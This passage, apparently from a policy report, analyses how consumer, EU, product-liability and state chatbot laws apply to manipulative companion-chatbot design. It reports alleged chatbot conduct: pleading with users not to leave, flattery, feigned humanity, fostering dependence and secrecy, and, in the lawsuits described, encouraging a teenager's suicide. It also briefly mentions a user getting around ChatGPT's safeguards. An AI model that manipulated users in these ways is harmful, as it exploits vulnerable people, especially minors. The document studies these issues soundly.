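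Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined Prime unintentionally or had trouble cancelling. The refunds average about $43 each, so the harm was small for each person but affected many people. Amazon must give customers a clear button to decline Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. An outside supervisor monitors the refunds.

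The changes to the screens may matter less than the money, because Amazon said it had already made them, in some cases years earlier (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025).

### Fortnite's purchase buttons

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free video game in which players buy costumes and dance moves with a virtual currency. In December 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with Epic over how it charged for these items. Epic saved the account holder's payment card by default, and until 2018 children could buy the currency by pressing buttons, without a parent's consent. Players could then buy an item with a single press and no confirmation screen. The game could charge them while they were waking it from sleep mode.

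An FTC guide for businesses describes confusing button assignments on a PlayStation controller. The cross button previewed some items and the square button bought them, while for other items the functions were reversed. Each screen might look acceptable alone, because the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the screens.

The FTC had more than a million complaints about unwanted charges as evidence of the effect. Epic's employees had also recommended a confirmation screen, which the company rejected, saying in part that it might reduce "impulse purchases". A designer reported hiding the refund request link and said no player had found it in the latest round of testing. When the designer asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior replied, "it is perfect where it is at".

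Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The order bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking the accounts of customers who dispute a charge. By December 2024, the FTC was sending out more than $72 million of the refund money.

The FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) describes narrower legal wrongs than the term "dark patterns" suggests: billing without express, informed consent and deactivating the accounts of people who disputed charges. Amazon's case also concerned payments. Neither settlement directly covers a chatbot that keeps a user talking for free, because it produces no unauthorised charge.

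A second case against Epic is more relevant to conversational AI because the alleged injury was to children's and teenagers' safety and mental health rather than their parents' finances. The FTC argued that Epic acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default for these players while matching them with strangers. It said some had been bullied, threatened or exposed to traumatic subjects such as suicide. Epic agreed to keep these features off unless a parent or teenager turned them on, and paid a separate $275 million penalty for breaching children's privacy rules. An agency could make the same argument about an AI companion that exposes minors to emotional pressure, but Epic settled, so no court tested it.

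### When a design becomes a dark pattern

California's consumer privacy law treats a user interface as a dark pattern if its design has the "substantial effect" of undermining people's autonomy or interfering with their decisions and choices. Under the state's regulations, an interface can meet this definition regardless of the business's intent. This rule suits chatbots because a model may learn to plead with users even if its operator never asked for that behavior.

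An experiment can measure such an effect, as De Freitas and colleagues showed, but California sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". The same result can look large or small. In their study, a sixfold increase in how long people stayed came to less than a minute and a half.

The definition also mainly serves, in the privacy law, to determine whether a person has validly consented to the use of personal data. A companion that generated pleas not to delete its memories would therefore come closer to breaking that law than one that generated pleas not to go to bed. A court would have to accept that a generated sentence is part of a "user interface", a term people more often apply to buttons and menus.

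### Unfair practices and platforms in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. Regulators usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and to make rational choices. If a practice targets an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

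DIGILAW and BEUC think that the directive is poorly suited to manipulation built into a product, because its "average consumer" is an unrealistic model of someone facing a system that adapts to each user. They have a point about lonely people, who are hard to present as an identifiable group. But the provisions on aggressive practices are more promising than that criticism implies. They cover harassment, coercion and undue influence, and they require authorities to consider all the circumstances, including the timing and persistence of the pressure and whether the trader exploited a misfortune that it knew about. Those factors describe interaction patterns rather well, including a system's use of what a user confided earlier.

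The practice must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have made. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission includes decisions to keep using a service, such as scrolling further through a feed, as well as purchases. Under that interpretation, staying in a chat after a plea to stay could qualify even if the user paid nothing. The guidance does not bind courts, and national authorities enforce the directive, so the same design may be judged differently in different countries.

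Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot normally does not fit that definition, although a public gallery of user-made characters might. Article 25 also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law.

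The Commission has relied on other parts of the DSA against addictive design. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and undergo yearly independent audits. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it without first assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

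In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law, citing its infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. This preliminary finding is an accusation to which TikTok can reply. The method would suit chatbots because the Commission examined patterns of use and what the company had done about them, and did not have to show that any single video was harmful. The duty it applied concerns the company's process, and the evidence comes from patterns of use.

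### The AI Act's threshold of significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To establish a breach, an authority has to show that:

1. the system used such a technique;
2. the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
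3. people consequently made a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
4. the decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

"Purposefully" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. DIGILAW and BEUC report that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines do not tie the word to the developer's personal intent, and conclude that an operator must install safeguards to keep a product from drifting into manipulation. An operator therefore could not defend itself simply by saying that the model had learned to plead on its own.

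The larger obstacle is the threshold of significant harm, which an extra minute of conversation would not meet. Psychological harm can count, and DIGILAW and BEUC infer from the Commission's examples that an AI companion meets the threshold when it causes dependency or addiction that may lead to self-harm or harm to others. They object that the law in effect permits manipulation below that threshold. A high threshold is easier to defend for an outright ban with fines this large if consumer law deals with the less serious cases.

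Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, and it has the same harm threshold. It clearly protects children. According to DIGILAW and BEUC, loneliness and grief do not qualify by themselves, although lonely people are among the most likely customers of a companion app. Under the Act's preamble, however, the harm from such exploitation may accumulate over time, so an authority could rely on months of messages. It would still need evidence that the messages, rather than an existing illness or bereavement, caused the harm.

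Many people hope that the Digital Fairness Act will close these gaps. DIGILAW and BEUC want it to ban addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. The Act is not yet law. The Commission held a public consultation between July and October 2025 and, in its 2026 work programme, scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so operators will not have to comply for some time.

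### What authorities have done about chatbots

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint with the FTC alleging that Replika used deceptive advertising and encouraged emotional dependence. In June the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. Anyone can send the FTC such a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

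In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint to the Department of Justice alleging that My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, posed risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, publicly objected to the referral and became the agency's chair a few days later.

Under Ferguson, the FTC opened a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children before and after release. The agency can demand such information without accusing a company of anything. The inquiry cannot end in a fine, but it can supply evidence for a later case. In the cases against Amazon and Epic, the companies' own measurements and messages were among the most damaging evidence.

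Utah's case against Snap, filed in June 2025, includes allegations about My AI, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. Private suits allege many of the same facts under product-liability law.

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025, calling sycophantic outputs dark patterns. They asked for safety tests, independent audits and procedures for notifying users exposed to harmful replies. The letter is a warning rather than a ruling, but its signers enforce their states' consumer laws, so companies have reason to take it seriously.

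The letter's "dark pattern" label fits sycophancy poorly. A dark pattern usually steers a particular decision, such as paying or giving consent, while sycophancy may influence no identifiable decision. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan and the user then invests savings in it, the decision is clear, but a prosecutor would struggle to name one if the chatbot praises a poem. The letter's requests for tests and audits suit the problem better than the label does, because they do not require finding a decision that each flattering reply distorted.

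Italy has gone furthest against a companion app, using data-protection law. Its data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the company behind the app, in May 2025. As DIGILAW and BEUC recount, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate and it did not properly verify users' ages. The authority could establish all this from company documents and the sign-up process, without deciding whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

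DIGILAW and BEUC tested age checks the following winter. When a tester gave an age that was too low, Replika blocked the email address. Character.AI and My AI refused the first attempt but let the tester try again with a higher age. Replika's stricter check may have resulted from the Italian case, though the test cannot establish that. The test also shows that a regulator can easily check whether a company has fixed this kind of fault.

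### Why a conversation is harder to prove than a screen

Amazon left its cancellation process largely unchanged in the United States from 2016 to 2023. The FTC could therefore attach screenshots of one customer's route to its complaint as good evidence of what millions of others had seen. A companion chatbot has no standard pages. It generates each reply afresh, so the same goodbye may produce a plea one evening and a friendly farewell the next.

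DIGILAW and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI with invented users for about six weeks. They acknowledge that such results are hard to reproduce, because replies vary between runs and the models change quickly. Each invented user also tried only one app, so differences between users might explain any difference between apps. An operator could dismiss a damaging transcript from such a test as a chance result, or as what that user had asked for.

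A measured rate of manipulation is harder to dismiss than individual transcripts. Replika responded manipulatively to 31% of 200 test farewells, so the true rate for that kind of test is plausibly between about 25% and 37%. Even 25% is too high to be an accident. But the rate could be quite different for someone who has used the app for a year.

Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can open Amazon's website and see whether the button to decline Prime is there. If a court ordered a chatbot operator to stop its product from pleading when users say goodbye, the operator could not guarantee that it would never plead again, so the order would need to set a tolerable rate. If the limit was one farewell in 1,000 and the true rate was one in 100, an inspector who sent 200 farewells would still have a 13% chance of seeing no plea.

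The dance studio's salesmen presumably also said something different to each student, and the FTC did not try to write their script. Its order prohibited particular tactics, but it also capped how much a student could owe the studio at any one time, which limited the damage whatever the salesmen said. An equivalent rule for a companion app might require a button that ends the conversation and stops all further messages until the user comes back, and an inspector could document that button with a photograph.

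## Lawsuits over product design and the free-speech defence

Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a relative's death have sued without waiting for an agency to act. Most of them describe the chatbot as a badly designed product, even when they are most troubled by what it wrote.

### Why plaintiffs sue over design

A lawsuit about harmful words alone can fail before trial. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from liability for content that other people post. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits private lawsuits over speech as well as direct government interference, because a court that awards damages uses state power. Product-liability law traditionally covers cars and water heaters but not ideas. In one earlier case, a court refused to extend it to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books.

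A claim about design may avoid all of these obstacles. Autoplay starts the next video regardless of who made it or what it shows, so a plaintiff can object to autoplay without objecting to any video. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that lawyers in the first social-media addiction trial focused on such features, while the companies repeatedly invoked the protection for third-party content.

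Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot operators because their models write the replies. Courts have not settled how far the law covers generated text, and characters written by users complicate the question. The First Amendment is a greater obstacle to a lawsuit over a chatbot than to one over autoplay, because a chatbot's plea not to leave consists entirely of words, even though it keeps the user in the app as autoplay does.

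### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling on whether the case could proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, but they remain unproven.

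Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. His therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems.

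In one exchange, Daenerys asked him to "stay loyal to me" and to ignore the romantic interest of other women. Other conversations were sexual. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible, and he took his own life moments later.

A filter that read only the last messages would probably have allowed them, since any parent might ask a child to come home soon. Garcia's case depended on the preceding months, in which the boy had fallen in love with a character in the app. He had also discussed suicide with it, according to court documents cited in ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*.

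Garcia also objected to features that an inspector could find without reading her son's conversations. The app did not confirm users' ages, and users could not report problems or exclude indecent content. It displayed dots as if a character were typing. The characters used hesitation sounds such as "uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

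In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The missing age checks are clearly a matter of design. The demand for loyalty is harder to classify, because a tendency to make such demands may come from the company's training and instructions but appears only in what the characters write.

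Conway's reasoning offers plaintiffs a way round this difficulty. She wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that would make almost any harmful message grounds for a design claim, since the software makes every message possible. Another judge could reasonably require a closer connection between a particular defect and the injury.

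Conway also found that the company could owe Sewell a duty of care, because it had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She allowed the deceptive trade practices claim to proceed because characters had insisted they were human. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact.

### What the judge decided about speech

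Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because its users had a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court allowed in the 1970s to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained how they were alike. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett suggested that a platform makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message, but that perhaps no human has made that choice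 if the platform lets an AI system decide what is hateful.

Conway therefore left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". Precedent also favoured the company. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* recounts that courts had often dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful media, including claims that the media had led a minor to suicide.

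The critics have a good point about listeners. Barrett was discussing software that removes other people's posts, whereas a chatbot's user has asked for the reply. If the free-speech right belongs to the reader, it is not obvious why it should depend on whether a human intended each sentence.

No appeals court resolved the matter. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the conversations caused Sewell's death. In November 2025, before the settlement was announced, Character.AI had begun to stop minors in the United States from having open-ended chats.

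### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), their lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged the 16-year-old's suicide and helped him plan it. The Raines also allege that it dissuaded him from confiding in his parents.

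The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* alleges design defects and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. For the strict liability claims, the parents must prove that the product was defective. They must prove that OpenAI was careless only for the negligence claims.

Persistent memory is one of the alleged defects. The parents claim that ChatGPT stored intimate details about Adam, and that OpenAI meant to foster dependence by combining this with simulated empathy, sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

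If those figures are right, OpenAI had evidence of a pattern but did not act on it. The family says OpenAI could have cut the conversations off. They allege that the company blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI published an admission that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. This helps them argue that the danger was foreseeable, but they must still prove that it led to his death.

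The case has not reached a verdict. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). OpenAI contends that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability.

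One of the newer cases goes well beyond recognisably dangerous messages. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, produced dark statements to deepen his engagement and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers.

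No filter would block the word "flourishing", and a count of 32 proves little by itself, because any tutor who discusses Aristotle will use the word often. The lawyers will need to show where the conversations were leading. They also allege clearer failures. For example, they say ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI would have a stronger free-speech defence for ChatGPT's discussion of philosophy than for its response to that question.

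The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court over the design of ChatGPT. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the case for the parallel state proceedings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so state and federal courts may reach different conclusions.

### The social-media addiction trials

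Social-media companies have already faced a jury over claims about addictive design. The first plaintiff to get a verdict was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and this worsened her mental health. Her case concerned features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors considered each company's negligence a substantial factor in the harm. That standard allows for other causes, so a jury can find that an app made one person's existing troubles worse without deciding whether such apps generally harm young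 people.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), so Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

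Thousands of similar cases are pending, and judges choose a few as "bellwethers" to show how juries respond and what the others may be worth. That process has produced little information since the first verdict. A case due for trial in July ended when three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claim against Meta. The next trial was to begin in Los Angeles at the end of October. Its two teenage plaintiffs blamed autoplay, infinite scroll and other features for compulsive use, depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Jones, 2026, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*). By 2 November all four companies had settled with them.

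Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes legal scholars who think the companies are settling to avoid unpredictable juries. One of them, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have a decent defence on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person. But jurors may not be receptive to it. After the March verdict, one juror told reporters that the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The settlements set no precedent, though they may bring families money.

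Meta also failed to get an early appeals ruling that Section 230 bars such cases. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that it could not yet hear the appeal because Section 230 may be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the judges did not decide whether the law protects the design features themselves.

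These trials show that a jury in a chatbot case may accept a claim about addictive design. They are a less certain guide to claims about emotional pressure, because a platform can switch off autoplay and keep every video, but an operator can't stop its chatbot from pleading with users without changing what it writes.

### The speech argument against limits on tone

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objects to much of the proposed regulation of chatbots. In *Same old playbook, new target*, it argues that developers express themselves through a chatbot's design and users through their prompts. On this view, time limits, lockouts and compulsory age checks all burden speech, and courts should treat them like the social-media laws they have already blocked in several states.

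FIRE's strongest example is a New York bill that would fine providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply results in demonstrable harm. The bill would give officials power over almost any subject, because true statements can harm people as well as false ones. FIRE also complains that California's 2025 chatbot law targets "rewarding" features without defining them, which may lead cautious developers to censor conversations.

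Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also complains that New York's 2026 law on chatbot features for minors is vague. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the group's view that the wording raises First Amendment concerns and could restrict tutoring tools. Brinsa also cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the reply could be encouragement or prohibited flattery.

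*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a statement against the bill by the Business Council, a New York employers' group, gives a similar example of a tutor that writes, "I think you did a great job on that answer." These organisations represent or defend companies that would have to comply, but their examples are fair. Even if legislators call flattery a design feature, an official must still read the sentence and decide whether the praise was excessive.

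### Conduct, safety and children

Defenders of such laws can answer that the First Amendment has never protected all speech. Governments punish fraud, threats and harassment even when they consist only of words. A chatbot that invents a need to keep a customer may be more like a dishonest salesman than a novelist.

That reply is strongest when the chatbot deceives someone or tries to sell something, because false commercial claims have no constitutional protection. It is weaker for honest praise and openly fictional affection. Legislators also cannot avoid the First Amendment by calling speech conduct. In a 2017 case about a Florida law that restricted what doctors could ask patients about guns, a federal appeals court said that "speech is speech" and that judges must analyse it as such.

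Product safety is a firmer basis for some rules. An age check, a reporting button or a system that responds to suicidal users can make an app safer without favouring any opinion. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer in the cases against OpenAI, goes further and describes the choice of "emotional intimacy over safety" as a design decision. That may well be true of how a company trains its model, but if the only remedy is for the chatbot to express less affection, a court will still have to consider the effect on speech.

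Legislators have more freedom to regulate when they are protecting minors, though less than many of them assume. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor quoted by ABA Journal, supports limits on chatbots that flatter users and express needs, saying such chatbots can draw people away from real relationships. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep sexual material from children. But in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed only that the games correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. The evidence on chatbots and loneliness has much the same weakness. Rules for minors may also require age checks for everyone, which would make adults give up some privacy before they can speak.

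### How strictly would a court examine each rule?

American courts first ask whether a law is content-neutral, meaning it applies the same way whatever a person says. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral, but a ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is not.

A law that regulates speech based on its content normally faces **strict scrutiny**. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law that still burdens speech faces **intermediate scrutiny**. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A safety rule that does not burden speech usually only has to be reasonable.

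If courts treat chatbot output as speech, three familiar proposals would probably fare as follows:

| Rule | Does the enforcer judge what the chatbot wrote? | Likely test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on flattery | Yes | Strict scrutiny | Separating flattery from deserved praise, and proving harm |
| Daily time limit | No | Intermediate scrutiny | It also ends useful conversations |
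| Ban on notifications | No, if it covers all of them | Intermediate scrutiny | It also stops reminders that users want |

A ban on flattery might forbid a chatbot to call an essay brilliant but would still allow it to call the same essay weak. The state would have to show that flattery seriously harms users and that a milder measure, such as a setting for a more critical tone, would not be enough. A ban limited to children would have a better chance, but the month-long trials of warmer and colder chatbots studied adults, so they provide little direct evidence for such a ban.

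Turning the ban into a pattern rule would help only a little. A rule against persistent flattery would restrict less speech because it would allow the occasional compliment, but an official would still have to read each message to decide whether it was flattery. Some pattern rules avoid this problem by counting events regardless of their content. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2021, regulators presume that a debt collector who calls someone more than seven times in seven days about a debt is harassing them, whatever the collector says. A comparable rule could limit how many messages an app sends after a user has ended the conversation. It would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge because the limit would apply whatever the messages said.

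A time limit is neutral about content but restricts a great deal of speech. It would cut off someone preparing for an exam or discussing an election as well as someone talking compulsively to a companion chatbot. For adults, a limit that users can change or switch off would be much safer legally. A compulsory limit might be hard to defend even if courts decided that chatbot output is not speech, because it would also stop users from writing their own prompts. If courts did decide that, a ban on flattery could be easier to defend than a compulsory limit.

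A notification ban burdens speech the least, because users can still open the app and talk for as long as they like. But in December 2024, a federal judge in California blocked a state limit on social-media notifications to minors at night and during school hours. One problem was that the limit applied only to social media, so a sports site could have sent a child the same alert about a match that a social network could not. A chatbot law that singled out companion apps would invite the same objection. Legislators could reduce the risk by covering every kind of app that sends such notifications and by letting users turn them on. If they banned only notifications that sound lonely or affectionate, an official would again have to judge the words.

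## How the new chatbot laws are worded

Many of the new chatbot laws try to protect children from emotional pressure, but they differ in what a prosecutor has to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026).

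A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. Every night for 300 nights, a 13-year-old tells a companion app that it is time for bed. One app answers politely on 299 nights but once replies, "Please don't go. I get lonely when you leave." Another makes the same plea on 90 nights, close to the rate De Freitas and colleagues measured for Replika.

### Notices and crisis protocols

New York and California passed early laws on AI companions in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes both as mainly requiring operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to have basic safety protocols, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line.

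*SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, sets out the terms of California's chatbot law, SB 243. The operator must show "a clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to take a break. The operator may not offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

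An inspector can check most of this by opening the app and reading the operator's website. Neither of the two invented apps breaks these rules, because pleading with a user to stay violates neither the notice requirements nor the crisis-response requirements. A child who chats for two and a half hours each evening would not see a break reminder. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that SB 243 lacks the restrictions on manipulative engagement that those two states adopted.

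Some crisis protocols depend on a history of interaction. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the operator must plan an "additional intervention" for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Checking compliance requires looking at more than one message, so this is a pattern rule, but the pattern is in what the user writes. A legislature could apply the same structure to the chatbot's behaviour, for example by requiring the operator to intervene when its chatbot responds to a user's second goodbye with another plea to stay.

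### New York's ban on outputs "at any point"

New York went much further with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. It defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does any of twelve listed things "at any point during" an interaction. Although the prohibition is worded as a rule about features, nine of the twelve things concern what the chatbot generates.

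The list includes outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or feels human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or contain "personal opinions or emotional appeals". It also includes flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret or to "self-isolate". The list also covers more familiar dangers, such as sexual content and the promotion of suicide.

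The app that pleads once and answers politely the other 299 times would still breach at least two items, because its plea is an emotional appeal and suggests that the chatbot feels lonely.

New York's act regulates individual outputs to prevent a pattern of interaction. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users put them aside, and exploit the children's attachment to prolong use. That kind of attachment takes time to form, but a court can read a sentence much more easily than it can assess a relationship, so the act bans the kinds of sentence that might build or exploit an attachment. Because the act includes the words "at any point", a single such sentence can breach it.

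An operator could still argue that one strange reply in 300 is an accident and not a "design feature". The argument has some basis in the text, because the offence is providing a feature rather than sending a message. A court that took "at any point" literally would probably reject it. The operator of the app that pleads on 90 nights could hardly make this argument, so evidence of a pattern may help the prosecution even though the act does not require it.

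This approach avoids the hardest parts of drafting a pattern rule, such as choosing a threshold and a period, but it also covers a good deal of harmless conversation. In the invented week at the start, Monday's message was "You told me Sundays feel lonely. How was yesterday?" A chatbot that asked a child this unprompted would probably breach the act, though a kind aunt might ask the same thing. A chatbot that told a child which verse of a poem it liked best might also breach the act, because that is a personal opinion.

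The list also has a gap for the tactic that kept adults talking longest in the farewell experiments, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Such a hint need not contain emotion, praise or any claim to a relationship. One item covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, but it is hard to see which guardrail a simple hint overrides. The state attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, which might close the gap.

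The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the law is vague. Its analyst Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law defines 14 terms, including "person" and "minor", but not "flattery", "sycophancy" or "emotional appeals". The attorney general may issue rules to clarify them, but operators have only about nine weeks between the signing and the start date.

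An absolute ban is also a problem for software whose replies vary. Suppose a million children each say goodbye once a day, and a well-tested chatbot pleads with the child to stay after one goodbye in 10,000. It would breach the act 100 times a day. If every large operator sometimes breaches the act, the attorney general's choice of whom to sue matters more than the act's wording.

### Washington's manipulative engagement techniques

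Washington's HB 2225 is more lenient about accidental violations. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). For minors, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques", meaning techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user.

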